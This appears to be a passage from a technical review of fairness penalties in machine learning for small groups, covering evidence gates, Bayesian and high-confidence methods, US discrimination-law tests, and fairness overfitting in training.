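Evidence of a disparity is often weak because the group is small. Suppose the small lender's model has a true disparity of 0.20. The standard error is 0.16, so the true disparity is only 1.23 standard errors from zero, and a test at the 5% level requires 1.96. The chance of detecting the disparity, known as the test's power, is about 23%. A hard gate would therefore set the penalty to zero in about three out of four samples, even though the model treats group B much worse.

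Even with unlimited applicants from group A, the power would rise only to 25%. With 100 from group A, the lender would need about 89 from group B to reach 80% power, a common target when designing studies.

SAFER's simulation shows the same pattern. The table gives the share of groups for which an unpenalised model's gap was significant in the training data, and so large enough to open the gate.

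| Groups | True gap | Average number of qualified people | Gap significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disadvantage | 0 | 105 | 7% |
| Disadvantaged, very small | 15 points | 6 | 11% |
| Disadvantaged, small | 15 points | 34 | 45% |
| Disadvantaged, larger | 15 points | 204 | 98% |

For the very small groups, the gate opened hardly more often with a true gap of 15 points than it did for the first-row groups with no gap. On Adult, a real dataset, the average threshold at the end of training was 0.27, so a typical subgroup needed a 27-point gap in true positive rates before SAFER applied the full penalty.

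Penalising unfairness less when the evidence is weak is hard to defend as a principle of fairness. A group may be small in the data because earlier discrimination kept its members from applying, and a gate that withholds the penalty until the evidence is strong would then protect them even less. It also gives organisations a reason to keep poor records, because they face a smaller penalty for groups they know less about. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* acknowledges that SAFER withholds the gradient that would reduce a real but uncertified disparity, and recommends treating the affected groups as unresolved instead of fair.

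A small group can still benefit when its gate is closed. In the simulation, the average gap for the very small disadvantaged groups on new data fell from 20 points to 13 with SAFER and to 16 with the squared-gap penalty, at similar log loss. The model couldn't see which group anyone belonged to, and all the disadvantaged groups had the same weakness in their data, so a correction for the larger groups also helped the smaller ones. A small group whose disadvantage has a different cause wouldn't benefit in this way.

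A softer gate would protect small groups better. One could multiply the ordinary penalty by Λ/(1 + Λ), though nobody appears to have tested this. The small lender would then keep 60% of its penalty and the large one 99%. The table shows the average penalty at λ = 1 over many samples of the small lender's size, excluding SAFER's small ungated term.

| Penalty | No true disparity | True disparity of 0.20 |
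|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Softer gate | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| SAFER's gate | 0.003 | 0.02 |

The softer gate removes nearly half of the penalty on pure noise and keeps about 70% of the penalty on a real disparity. SAFER's gate removes almost all of the penalty on noise but keeps only a tenth of the penalty on a real disparity. No gate can do both well with ten people, so the choice depends on whether it is worse to penalise noise or to under-penalise a real disparity.

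**Pooling** combines evidence from similar groups. Suppose a lender has 20 groups of ten applicants, each with a true disparity of 0.20 compared with the 100 applicants in group A. Testing the 20 groups together raises the power from 23% to about 91%. But merging groups can hide disparities, as it did in the COMPAS data. If half of the lender's groups were favoured by 0.20 and half disfavoured by 0.20, the pooled gap would be zero.

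One compromise is partial pooling, also known as hierarchical modelling, which estimates each group's gap as a weighted average of its own figure and the average for similar groups. The more data a group has, the more weight its own figure gets. If true gaps vary between groups with a standard deviation of 0.10, the figure for a group of ten gets a weight of about 27%. If that group had a measured gap of 0.20 and similar groups averaged 0.15, its estimated gap would be 0.16. Its penalty would depend mostly on how the model treats similar groups, which is far better than a penalty of zero, provided that the groups are alike.

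**Collecting more data** is the only reply that removes the uncertainty, but it takes time, and the lender still has to choose a penalty for the model it trains today. It also requires organisations to record people's race and sex, which US policy is starting to discourage. Greene (2026), in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*, reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces laws against workplace discrimination, voted 2–1 in July 2026 to propose ending a 60-year-old requirement that companies with at least 100 employees report the race and sex of their workers by job category each year. These reports cover employees, not applicants, so they can't show whether a hiring model is fair, but without the requirement employers would have one less reason to keep demographic records.

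When a group is too small for any test, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends looking instead at which inputs the model uses, how the protected attribute could affect the outcome, and what is known about the organisation's past practice. For example, an auditor who finds that a model marks people down for attending a particular school can ask why without needing a large sample.

### The same choice in discrimination law

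This problem has arisen in American employment law since the 1970s, and the law has two rules of thumb for it that often conflict. One of them, the four-fifths rule, ignores sample size. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978.

The other rule is a significance test. In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a case about the selection of grand jurors in Texas, the Supreme Court wrote that a difference of more than "two or three standard deviations" from the expected number would make a social scientist doubt that chance was the cause. Random selection would have produced about 688 Mexican Americans among the 870 people summoned, but there were only 339, a difference of about 29 standard deviations. The Court cited the same test in an employment case that year, *Hazelwood School District v. United States*.

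If the two lenders were employers, both would fail the four-fifths rule, because group B's selection rate is 67% of group A's. Only the large one would fail the significance test, because its gap between the groups is about 12 standard deviations, while the small one's is 1.2. An employer can also pass the four-fifths rule but fail the significance test. If it hires 50% of 10,000 men and 48% of 10,000 women, the women's rate is 96% of the men's, but the gap is 2.8 standard deviations.

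The Guidelines address both conflicts by allowing agencies to act on smaller differences that are statistically and practically significant, and to disregard larger ones that rest on small numbers and are not statistically significant. This is an evidence gate with the same weakness as SAFER's. An employer with few minority applicants can treat them badly for years without producing a significant result.

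Both rules serve mainly to show disparate impact, where a seemingly neutral practice disadvantages one group without a good business reason. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the EEOC's interpretation of disparate-impact law, including the Guidelines, is unconstitutional. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, selection procedures would be presumed to be related to the job under the opinion. Under that standard, even overwhelming statistical evidence of a disparity would rarely be enough to win a case.

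The Guidelines have since lost influence, though more slowly in the private sector. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* explains that the federal government's personnel office removed references to them from its own hiring rules, effective 31 July, with limited effect on private employers. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected that a final rule rescinding the agency's interpretation of the Guidelines would be issued in November 2026 and take effect in January 2027, but the agency had not yet issued one. The law firm Ogletree Deakins points out that the agenda only states the agency's intentions and does not change existing law.

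The Justice Department's opinion does not bind courts. According to Husch Blackwell, former leaders of the EEOC and other agencies replied that the Supreme Court has upheld disparate-impact claims for many years, and Congress wrote such claims into the Civil Rights Act in 1991. Rescinding the Guidelines would weaken the four-fifths rule, which comes from them, but the significance test would survive because it comes from Supreme Court decisions.

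## Should weakly evidenced unfairness be penalised in full, or more?

With an evidence gate, a lender avoids correcting gaps that are due to chance, but also leaves a small group's disadvantage uncorrected until the evidence is strong. Bayesian fairness, an older approach, averages unfairness over the possibilities, so a possible disparity counts in proportion to its probability. High-confidence methods, which are also older, assume the disparity is about as large as the data allow and reject any model whose disparity might exceed a set limit.

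### Averaging over what might be true

Dimitrakakis, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Fairness*, consider a decision-maker who is unsure how people's records, groups and outcomes are related. Let θ be one possible description of those relationships and β(θ) its posterior probability. The decision-maker looks for the rule that maximises

∫ [(1 − λ) · E_θ(utility) − λ · E_θ(unfairness)] dβ(θ)

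Here λ runs from 0 to 1 and corresponds to an ordinary penalty weight of λ/(1 − λ). In the experiments, a correct prediction has a utility of 1 and a wrong one 0. Unfairness is the departure from balance, a condition much like equalized odds. Dimitrakakis and colleagues train a rule by drawing 16 descriptions from the posterior and using gradient descent on the average result. This method is similar in form to dropout averaging, but it averages over possible facts about the population rather than versions of the fitted model.

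Unfairness should be measured in each possible description before averaging. Suppose a lender thinks that a certain rule would approve group B either 20 percentage points less often than group A or 20 points more often, with equal probability. The disparity is 0.20 in both cases, so the average disparity is also 0.20, and training has a reason to look for a rule that is closer to equal in both. Averaging the descriptions first would give a measured unfairness of zero, because the two groups do equally well in the averaged description.

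One might instead demand perfect balance under every possible description. Dimitrakakis and colleagues prove that this can leave only a trivial rule, which ignores the records and gives everyone the same chance of approval. A small invented example shows why. Suppose records are weak, middling or strong, and compare people with the same true outcome:

- Under one description, group B has more weak records and fewer middling ones than group A. Balance then requires the same approval rate for weak and middling records, but the lender can still favour strong ones.
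- Under another, group B has more middling records and fewer strong ones. Balance then requires the same rate for middling and strong records, but the lender can still turn down weak ones.

If both descriptions are possible, all three rates must be equal, which makes the records useless. The averaged objective avoids this by allowing small imbalances, especially under unlikely descriptions.

Dimitrakakis and colleagues compared their averaged objective with the shortcut in an artificial test. Each applicant had one of eight possible records, and the prior covered eight candidate descriptions, one of them true. Over ten runs of 100 observations each, the two methods achieved the same utility, but the averaged objective led to less unfairness. Its advantage grew with λ and disappeared as the data identified the true description. The test was favourable because in practice analysts can't count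 on the truth being one of eight candidates.

They also trained the methods on 6,000 COMPAS records and tested them on 1,214. The methods did equally well when fairness had no weight, but the Bayesian one did better whenever it had any. The test data covered 12 combinations of race and sex, so some of the measured imbalances must have been based on very few people. In a further experiment, the decision-maker learned a defendant's outcome and group only after choosing one of the two actions. The Bayesian method then did better even when fairness had no weight, perhaps because it relied less on the scarce early data.

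Panero and colleagues note that Bayesian methods are still rare in fair machine learning. A recent example, *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (Kher, Do and colleagues, 2026), chooses among already trained models while they are in use. Each model's utility is its accuracy minus λ times its disparity, minus the cost of running it. For every new case, the method draws one plausible value of each model's accuracy and approval rates from Beta posteriors, then uses the model with the highest utility. A model with little data sometimes gets a high utility by chance, so the method tries it and learns more about it.

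Doubt therefore leads to data collection, which a training penalty can't bring about. Data collection is slower when one group is small. In Kher and colleagues' upper limit on the total utility lost while learning, the main fairness term grows with 1/√π, where π is the smaller group's share of cases. At both lenders, the smaller group makes up one-eleventh of applicants, so that term is 2.3 times as large as it would be for two equal groups.

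### Releasing only what passes a test

High-confidence methods come from a 2019 article in *Science*, *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, by Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues. They called such methods Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user chooses a measure of unfairness, a limit ε and an acceptable failure rate, say 5%. The designer must then build a training procedure for which

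P(unfairness of the returned model ≤ ε) ≥ 95%

The probability refers to the procedure. If many lenders each ran it on their own sample, at most 5% of them would get a model over the limit. To achieve this, the procedure splits the data in two. It uses one part to find an accurate model that seems likely to pass, and the other to calculate an upper confidence bound on that model's unfairness. It returns the model if the bound is within the limit, and "no solution found" otherwise.

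An ordinary penalty gives no such assurance. Its user has to guess which λ will keep unfairness acceptable, and the right value depends on the data. Thomas and colleagues illustrated this with simulated diabetes patients. A standard algorithm, whose objective penalised low blood sugar, often proposed insulin doses that made low blood sugar more common. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it could still improve on the initial treatment after one to five months of data.

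The fairness tests used records of 43,303 Brazilian students. Three standard methods for predicting university grades from entrance exams overestimated men's grades and underestimated women's. The Seldonian versions kept the average errors for men and women within 0.05 grade points of each other with about 95% probability. In a second task, predicting whether a student's average would exceed 3.0, the Seldonian classifiers were the only ones to reliably satisfy all five fairness definitions tested. Two existing fairness methods, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, each violated at least one.

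Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, put an upper confidence bound into the training loss itself. Their method, FRG, converts each person's record into a representation, a list of numbers from which other organisations can train their own models. The aim is that, with 90% probability, no model built on the representation will have a disparity above ε. It works as follows:

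1. **Propose a representation.** Training minimises the usual loss plus λ times the amount by which the upper bound exceeds ε. The computer adjusts λ during training, so the pressure can grow while the bound is too high.
2. **Find the worst case.** A second model, the adversary, tries to predict each person's group from the representation. For a yes-or-no prediction Ŷ and two groups coded S = 0 and 1, the disparity equals |Cov(Ŷ, S)|/Var(S), so the model that tracks group membership most closely has the largest disparity.
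3. **Test it on other people.** FRG calculates a confidence interval for the adversary's signed gap on held-out data and takes the end further from zero. If that figure is above ε, the answer is "no solution found".

After a failure, FRG does not try again with the same test data. If someone tested 20 unacceptable representations, each with an independent 10% chance of passing by luck, there would be an 88% chance that at least one passed.

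Training can still overfit the bound it optimises, so Luo and colleagues inflate the confidence interval during training. However, their formula multiplies the bound after subtracting ε, which doesn't change whether a representation meets the limit. The condition becomes stricter only if the interval is inflated before the subtraction.

Tests of FRG used Adult, Californian census data and health insurance records, with 20 training runs per setting. FRG kept the disparity within the limit at least 90% of the time and returned a representation at least 90% of the time. Most of the six rival methods broke the limit too often on at least some datasets. FARE, which also provides certificates, stayed within the limit, but its certified bounds were often several times higher than the limit. Twenty runs are too few to confirm that a method fails at most 10% of the time, since one with no failures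 in 20 could still have a true failure rate of up to 14%. The guarantee also depends on a strong adversary, because a weak one would miss the worst case.

### What each rule charges the two lenders

The rules are easiest to compare as penalties on the two lenders from the running example, both with a measured disparity of 0.20. The hard gate here charges the full measured disparity if it is significant at the 5% level and nothing otherwise. For the average, treat the true signed gap as normally distributed around the measured one, with a standard deviation σ equal to the standard error. The average disparity is then

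σ√(2/π) · exp(−δ²/(2σ²)) + δ · (1 − 2Φ(−δ/σ))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The 95% upper bound is δ + 1.645σ. The slopes hold σ fixed.

| | Small lender (110 people) | Large lender (11,000 people) | Slope in δ, small lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary penalty | 0.20λ | 0.20λ | 1.00λ |
| Hard gate | 0 | 0.20λ | 0 |
| Duong–Conrad penalty | 0.23λ | 0.20λ | 0.85λ |
| Average | 0.22λ | 0.20λ | 0.78λ |
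| 95% upper bound | 0.47λ | 0.23λ | 1.00λ |

The rules hardly differ for the large lender, where every slope is about 1.00λ, but for the small lender the penalties range from zero to more than twice the measured disparity.

Averaging gives the small lender a slightly larger penalty than an ordinary one would, but the penalty's slope, which pushes the model towards equality, is 22% smaller. There is an 89% chance that the model really favours group A, in which case narrowing the measured gap helps, and an 11% chance that it favours group B, in which case narrowing the gap does harm. The slope is λ times the difference between these probabilities, or 0.78λ. It falls to 0.46λ at a disparity of 0.10 and to zero at equality, so averaging works like a gentle evidence gate. If, as in an earlier example, reducing the gap by x raises the prediction loss by 4x², then at λ = 1 averaging would leave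 the small lender with a gap of about 0.13, compared with 0.11 under the Duong–Conrad penalty and 0.075 under an ordinary one.

The upper bound, by contrast, more than doubles the penalty but barely changes the push, because the extra 0.27 depends mainly on the number of people. With a fixed λ, a model trained on the bound would end up close to one trained on the ordinary penalty. The extra caution matters only when the model has to meet a limit. If that limit, ε, is 0.30, the large lender's measured gap can be as high as 0.27, but the small lender's has to be below about 0.03. FRG applies the limit during training by adjusting λ, which can keep rising until the bound meets it.

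Over many samples of the small lender's size, the upper bound would average about 0.39 if the model treated both groups equally and about 0.47 if the true disparity were 0.20. Most of the penalty therefore comes from having little data. A lender could reduce it by recruiting more applicants from group B. With 100 people in that group and the same approval rates, the bound would fall from 0.47 to 0.31. An evidence gate, by contrast, rewards a lender for not collecting more data.

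### The cost of a miss and of a false alarm

Each rule suits a different view of which mistake is worse. If all gaps are equally likely before the data are seen, a penalty gated by a two-sided 5% test applies only when there is at least a 97.5% chance that the group with the lower measured rate is truly disadvantaged. That threshold makes sense if correcting a disadvantage that doesn't exist is 39 times as bad as ignoring a real one, a ratio few people would defend for loan decisions.

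The 95% upper bound will usually overstate the disparity. It is the best single figure to use if understating the disparity by one point is 19 times as bad as overstating by one point. Averaging gives every point of possible disparity the same weight, so a 10% chance of a 40-point gap counts as much as a 40% chance of a 10-point gap. Someone who thinks large disparities are disproportionately harmful could average the squared gap instead.

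Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, argue that fairness research should describe both how severe a harm is and how uncertain it is, as risk analysts do for nuclear power or food safety. They illustrate this with the four-fifths rule, under which an employer's ratio of selection rates looks illegal if it is below 0.8. More variability makes such a ratio more likely if the expected ratio is 0.85, but less likely if it is 0.75.

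With the two lenders, uncertainty also counts against a lender whose estimated disparity is below the regulator's limit and in favour of one whose estimate is above it. If the limit is 0.30, the small lender has roughly a one in five chance of exceeding it and the large lender has almost none. If the limit is 0.10, the chance is about 74% for the small lender and nearly 100% for the large one. The Duong–Conrad utility has the same property, but its turning point is always 0.5, whereas a regulator can choose a limit that matches the harm.

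Wilson and colleagues reviewed research on hiring tools and found that 21 of 28 sets of results included no estimate of variability. They also found that 20 of 21 fairness metrics measured only severity. The second finding is less serious, because an analyst can put a confidence interval around almost any metric. The remaining metric measures how well a model can guess someone's group from other data, which doesn't show how certain it is that the tool is unfair.

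They then reanalysed an experiment in which language models ranked equally qualified résumés with names typical of different groups. For one model, the ratio of selection rates between black and white men averaged 0.763, with a 95% interval of 0.759 to 0.768. It was below 0.8 in 55% of the screening tests and below 0.666, a threshold they derived from a significance test, in 21%. Moving the threshold changed the estimated risk far more than sampling error did.

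Wilson and colleagues describe the variability in this case as minimal because the average is so precise. But the ratios in individual tests ranged from 0.04 to 1. An employer filling one job faces that whole range, so the precise average is little help.

### Pressing for fairness where outcomes are hard to predict

*Fairness through Aleatoric Uncertainty* (Tahir, Cheng and Liu, 2023) also gives fairness more weight where uncertainty is higher, but the uncertainty is about each person's outcome. If loan applicants' records don't show who will repay, no model can gain much accuracy on those applicants, so training might as well concentrate on fairness for them and on accuracy for applicants whose outcomes are easy to predict.

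The GAIA method uses a Bayesian neural network to estimate how unpredictable each person's outcome is. A second model then minimises a weighted log loss plus the difference between the two groups' weighted log losses. The published formulas give the accuracy term more weight for unpredictable cases and the fairness term more weight for predictable ones. This is the opposite of the paper's description, and is presumably a misprint.

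On the Adult and German credit data, Tahir and colleagues report a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than seven existing methods in most comparisons. Their results on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, are mixed:

| | FairBatch | FairMixup | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.562 | 0.549 | 0.602 |
| Equal opportunity difference | 0.035 | 0.044 | 0.021 |
| Average odds difference | 0.047 | 0.041 | 0.108 |

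GAIA had the smallest gap in true positive rates, but its average odds difference, which also includes false positives, was more than twice that of its rivals. All three methods were only slightly more accurate than guessing, which would score 0.5.

Their theoretical case is weak as well. They argue that the difference in log loss is proportional to the average odds difference, but two groups can have equal losses and very different kinds of error. They also show that removing the least predictable cases improves both accuracy and fairness. That would happen with almost any model, since error rates have less room to differ between groups when there are fewer errors.

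GAIA's weights don't account for small samples. If the two lenders' applicants were equally predictable, GAIA would give them the same weights, however many applicants each lender had. An ordinary penalty already acts most strongly on applicants whose predicted probability is near 50%, and GAIA strengthens this effect.

### How much depends on the prior

Averaging requires a prior, and with ten people in a group the prior has a lot of influence. The small lender's figure of 0.22 comes from treating every gap as equally plausible at the start. The uniform prior on each group's approval rate, which Duong and Conrad use, gives 0.20. More informative priors change the result much more. The table uses normal distributions with a standard deviation of 0.10 around the expected gap.

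| Expected gap before seeing the data | Small lender | Large lender |
|---|---|---|
| No opinion | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| About 0 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| About 0.30 in group A's favour | 0.27 | 0.20 |

A lender has an interest in choosing the second row, and a campaigner might choose the third. An analyst could estimate the prior from similar lenders' records, which would at least let others check the choice.

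Even a prior that seems neutral can create a disparity. O'Neill and Costello (2026), in *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning*, point out that the uniform prior pulls a small group's estimated rate towards 50% more than a large group's. Suppose a lender approves 90 of 100 people in one group and 9 of 10 in the other. Both measured rates are 90%, but the Bayesian estimates are 89% and 83%. O'Neill and Costello defend such differences as the rational result of knowing less about the smaller group. That is reasonable for estimating a rate, but a penalty on the gap between the two estimates would push the lender to favour the small group solely because of the prior.

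Averaging can also lead to randomised decisions. Dimitrakakis and colleagues say informally that the more uncertain the decision-maker is, the more random its rule becomes. Two applicants with identical records could then get different answers, which a lender would struggle to justify to the one it rejected. O'Neill and Costello rule this out by requiring identical people to get identical predictions.

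### When no model qualifies

A method that is allowed to return no model can meet any guarantee by never returning one, as *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) acknowledges. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) therefore also requires consistency, meaning that if a useful fair model exists, the chance of finding one must approach 100% as the amount of data grows. This rules out a method that never returns a model, but it gives no guarantee for a sample of fixed size.

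The small lender would almost certainly get a refusal. If it reserved 10% of its data for the test, as Luo and colleagues did, it would test on 11 people, about one of them from group B. Even if it could test on all 100 people in group A and measured a gap of exactly zero, it would need 186 people from group B to show that the disparity was below 0.10, assuming approval rates around 60%.

The consequences of a refusal matter as much as its frequency. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* suggests returning to an existing method, such as the lender's current scoring system, but doesn't assume that method meets the fairness limit. A refusal could therefore keep a worse system in place. The paper also says its approach may not be viable where some decision has to be made. According to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), Seldonian methods can certify the models they return but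 can't regulate a model that somebody else has trained.

A method can also withhold predictions for particular people. O'Neill and Costello warn that withholding them whenever confidence is low will affect small minorities most often. In their version of the Adult data, 37% of non-white people were in groups of 25 or fewer people with identical records, compared with 9% of white people.

Their own classifier declines to predict only when the evidence rules out both answers. If 50 of 100 people with identical records have high incomes, predicting "high" for everyone is clearly wrong, and so is predicting "low". The classifier declined for 9.6% of people in the COMPAS data, 11.3% in a bank's marketing data and 50.4% in Adult. The affected groups in Adult had about 360 members on average, so the smallest groups still get predictions. But a system that declines for half the population leaves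 those decisions to someone else, and it could instead report a 50% probability, which would describe people like those in the example accurately.

### Over-correcting a small group

A strict upper bound can also damage the models that pass. With a limit of 0.30, the small lender's measured gap has to be almost zero. If it approves 60 of the 100 people in group A, it must approve exactly six of the ten in group B, because approving five or seven would create a gap of 0.10 and put the bound above the limit.

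Matching ten people this closely means fitting chance variation among them, which can create a real disparity in a model that had none, just as a heavy ordinary penalty can. A test on separate data can catch such mistakes only if it includes enough people from group B, and a lender with data on that many would have much less of this problem.

The easiest way to reduce the bound may be to give everyone the same decision. Under the usual large-sample formula, a model that approves nobody has a measured gap of zero, a standard error of zero and an upper bound of zero, so it passes any limit. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* warns that bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data, are also unreliable for very small groups. If the model approves nobody, every resample would contain only rejections, so the bootstrap bound would also be zero.

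Hoeffding's inequality, one of the tools that Thomas and colleagues suggest, closes this loophole because its margin depends only on the number of people. For the small lender, the margin is 0.41 whatever the approval rates, which puts the upper bound at 0.61. Any model with equal measured approval rates, including one that rejects everyone, would have a bound of 0.41. With ten people in group B, the lender therefore could not certify any model against a limit of 0.40, however fair the model was.

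## Does a model that is fair on its training data stay fair on new people?

A model that is fair on its training data is often unfair on new people, especially when one group is small. Suppose the small lender's model approves 60 of 100 applicants from group A and 4 of 10 from group B, and would approve future applicants at the same rates. With a fairness penalty, training favours any change that gets two more of those ten people approved. The model might start giving more weight to a steady record of paying rent, which would also help future applicants from group B. Or it might start approving people who work for a certain bakery and live on a certain street, because two of the rejected applicants from group B happen to do both. Both changes close the gap in the training data, but the second still leaves a gap of 20 percentage points among new applicants.

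A model overfits when it fits quirks of its training data that do not recur in new data. A model can overfit both its predictions and the fairness term, but the fairness term is easier to overfit because it can depend on very few people.

Very simple corrections have a milder version of this problem. Suppose the lender leaves the model alone and lowers group B's cut-off until six of the ten are approved. A single cut-off cannot be fitted to each person individually, but it is still a guess based on ten people's scores. The training gap is now zero, but the true gap averages about 12 percentage points in one direction or the other. For the large lender, the same procedure would leave an average true gap of about 1.3 points.

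### Why the smallest group matters most

Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, derived limits on how much the disparity can be expected to rise between training data and new data. They first ask how much one person can change the measured gap. Replacing one record changes it by at most

1/(n_A + 2) + 1/(n_B + 2)

where the 2s prevent division by zero. For the small lender this is 0.093, and 0.083 of it comes from group B. Adding 10,000 people to group A would only reduce the total to 0.083, but adding ten people to group B would reduce it to 0.055.

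For equalized odds, the corresponding limit is 2/(n + 2), where n is the number of people in the smallest combination of group and outcome. If five of the ten people in group B would repay, n is 5 and the limit is 0.29.

The second ingredient is the mutual information I between the model and its training data, which is how much one could learn about the training records by inspecting the finished model. A model that ignores its data has an I of zero and cannot overfit. For statistical parity with fixed group sizes, the simplest version of the result is

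expected rise in disparity ≤ √( (n/2) · (1/(n_A + 2) + 1/(n_B + 2))² · I )

where n is the total number of people. Outcomes do not appear in it, since approval rates do not depend on who repays.

This version is misleading when the groups are very unequal in size, because it treats every person as if they had as much influence as a member of the smallest group. Adding 9,900 people to the small lender's group A would make the limit more than eight times as high if the term I stayed the same, even though the real error would fall slightly. Laakom and colleagues derive tighter versions, which followed the observed error closely in their experiments.

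In *End-to-End Fairness Optimization with Fair Decision-Focused Learning*, Wang and Chen (2026) train models that help divide scarce resources, such as healthcare. Their objective combines prediction error, the gap in prediction error between groups, and the loss from acting on imperfect predictions. They prove that the trained model's expected result on this objective approaches the best achievable at a rate of 1/√N. This bound can look reassuring because N counts something other than people.

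N is the number of past allocation problems, each involving many people, and the gap is calculated within each problem and then averaged. If every problem included only a few people from one group, a large N would not remove the upward bias that noise causes in each gap. The guarantee also covers only the sum of the three terms, so the gap between groups could be well above its best value if the other two terms offset it.

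### Overfitting in experiments

Laakom and colleagues trained neural networks on the COMPAS data, with and without fairness penalties, and measured the disparity between men and women on the training data and on new people. The disparity was larger on new people for every method, and the increase was greatest when there was little training data. Some penalties made the increase slightly smaller, while others made it up to twice as large as it was without a penalty. A larger increase does not necessarily mean a less fair model, because a penalised model usually has a smaller disparity on the training data.

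They then tried drawing half of each training batch from each sex. The table shows the disparity on new people.

| Penalty | Training records | Ordinary batches | Balanced batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffDP (gap in average predictions) | 250 | 0.056 | 0.042 |
| DiffDP | 2,500 | 0.026 | 0.003 |
| HSIC (a general measure of dependence) | 250 | 0.101 | 0.059 |
| HSIC | 2,500 | 0.098 | 0.008 |
| Prejudice Remover | 250 | 0.128 | 0.106 |
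| Prejudice Remover | 2,500 | 0.136 | 0.126 |

Laakom and colleagues describe this as a consistent tenfold reduction, but it was roughly tenfold only for DiffDP and HSIC with 2,500 records. They also present it as support for their theory of overfitting. However, balancing helped those two penalties most when there was plenty of data, which is when overfitting should matter least. Balancing the batches more likely helps by making the penalty less noisy at each step.

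Large networks can overfit in a way that switches the penalty off. If a network classifies every training case correctly, both groups have a true positive rate of 100%, so the equal-opportunity gap is zero and there is nothing to penalise. On new people the network makes mistakes, and it may make more of them for one group. (Statistical parity is less vulnerable, because a perfectly accurate model still has a gap if the groups' true repayment rates differ.)

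Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues found in *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks* (2021) that large networks for face recognition and medical diagnosis overfitted their fairness objectives. According to *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks* (2023), the team suspected that high training accuracy was making the models look fair, so they also tried training the models normally and then applying the fairness penalty only to held-out data.

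A difference between training and test results may come from small subgroups rather than overfitting. Lee, Antonio and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes*, penalised the statistical dependence of COMPAS predictions on sex, ethnicity and age together. They plotted average predicted risk by age for each combination of sex and ethnicity. With the penalty, the curves were flatter and closer together in the training data than in the test data. Lee and colleagues attribute the unevenness to small subgroups. Only 71 people in the training set were over 65, and one subgroup had five of them.

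The test set was a quarter of the size of the training set, so its averages would be about twice as noisy even without overfitting. The overall fairness measures were still slightly better on the test data, and Lee and colleagues conclude that the model did not overfit. That seems right for the population as a whole, but a subgroup of five is too small to tell.

### Setting the penalty weight on separate data

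One remedy is to fit the model on one set of people and enforce fairness on another. In *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018) split the training data in half. They fit the model's parameters on the first half, given the current penalty weights, and adjust those weights on the second half. A weight rises when the model violates the corresponding constraint on the second half and falls when the model more than satisfies it.

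This works because the second half affects the model only through the weights, one for each constraint. A handful of weights can't memorise ten people the way a network with thousands of parameters can. For two versions of the method, Cotter and colleagues prove that the error in the constraints depends on the number of constraints and the size of the second half, however complex the model is.

They compared this with using all the training data for both purposes. The table shows the largest constraint violation on new data, averaged over 100 runs. A negative number means the model satisfied every constraint with some room left. The fairness rules differed between datasets, so the rows are not comparable.

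| Dataset | No constraint | Shared data | Separate data | Error rate, shared | Error rate, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime in US communities | 0.300 | 0.022 | −0.008 | 17.3% | 19.9% |
| Matching business records | 0.278 | 0.073 | 0.072 | 22.2% | 22.1% |
| Adult | 0.075 | 0.011 | 0.005 | 15.6% | 16.9% |
| COMPAS | 0.046 | 0.038 | 0.004 | 35.3% | 37.8% |

Separate data helped on three of the four datasets. On the business records, the models already violated the constraints in training, so overfitting was not the only problem.

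On the COMPAS data, a network trained without the constraint had a fairness violation of 0.004 on the training data but 0.046 on new people, and its error rate rose from 21.6% to 35.3%. Adding the constraint on the same training data changed almost nothing, because the violation there was already close to zero. Cotter and colleagues deliberately chose networks that were too complex for these datasets, so the benefit would probably be smaller with a simpler model.

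Enforcing fairness on separate data prevents memorisation but increases sampling error. If the small lender split its data in half, it would enforce fairness using 50 people from group A and 5 from group B. The standard error of the gap would rise from 0.16 to about 0.23.

### One training run is a sample of one

In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained 100 logistic regressions on random resamples of the COMPAS training data to see how much predictions depend on the training sample. All 100 models predicted a new arrest for one defendant, but they split evenly on another, so that defendant's prediction depended entirely on which model was used.

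Cooper and colleagues measure this with self-consistency, the probability that two models trained on different samples agree about a person. If B₁ of B models predict yes and B₀ predict no, it is

1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1))

Self-consistency is 1 when all the models agree and about 0.5 when they split evenly. With random forests trained on COMPAS, about half of the defendants had a self-consistency below 0.7, which corresponds to a split of roughly 82 to 18. Nearly a quarter had a self-consistency close to 0.5.

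Their remedy is to train 101 models, take a majority vote, and make no prediction for anyone whose self-consistency is below 0.75. A second version averages away some of the variation before voting, so it makes predictions for more people. On Adult, the gap between men's and women's false negative rates was 6.3 percentage points for single models on average, 4.1 with the first version and 5.8 with the second. On COMPAS, the gap in false positive rates between white and non-white defendants was 2.1 points for single logistic regressions, 3.0 with the first version and 1.8 with the second.

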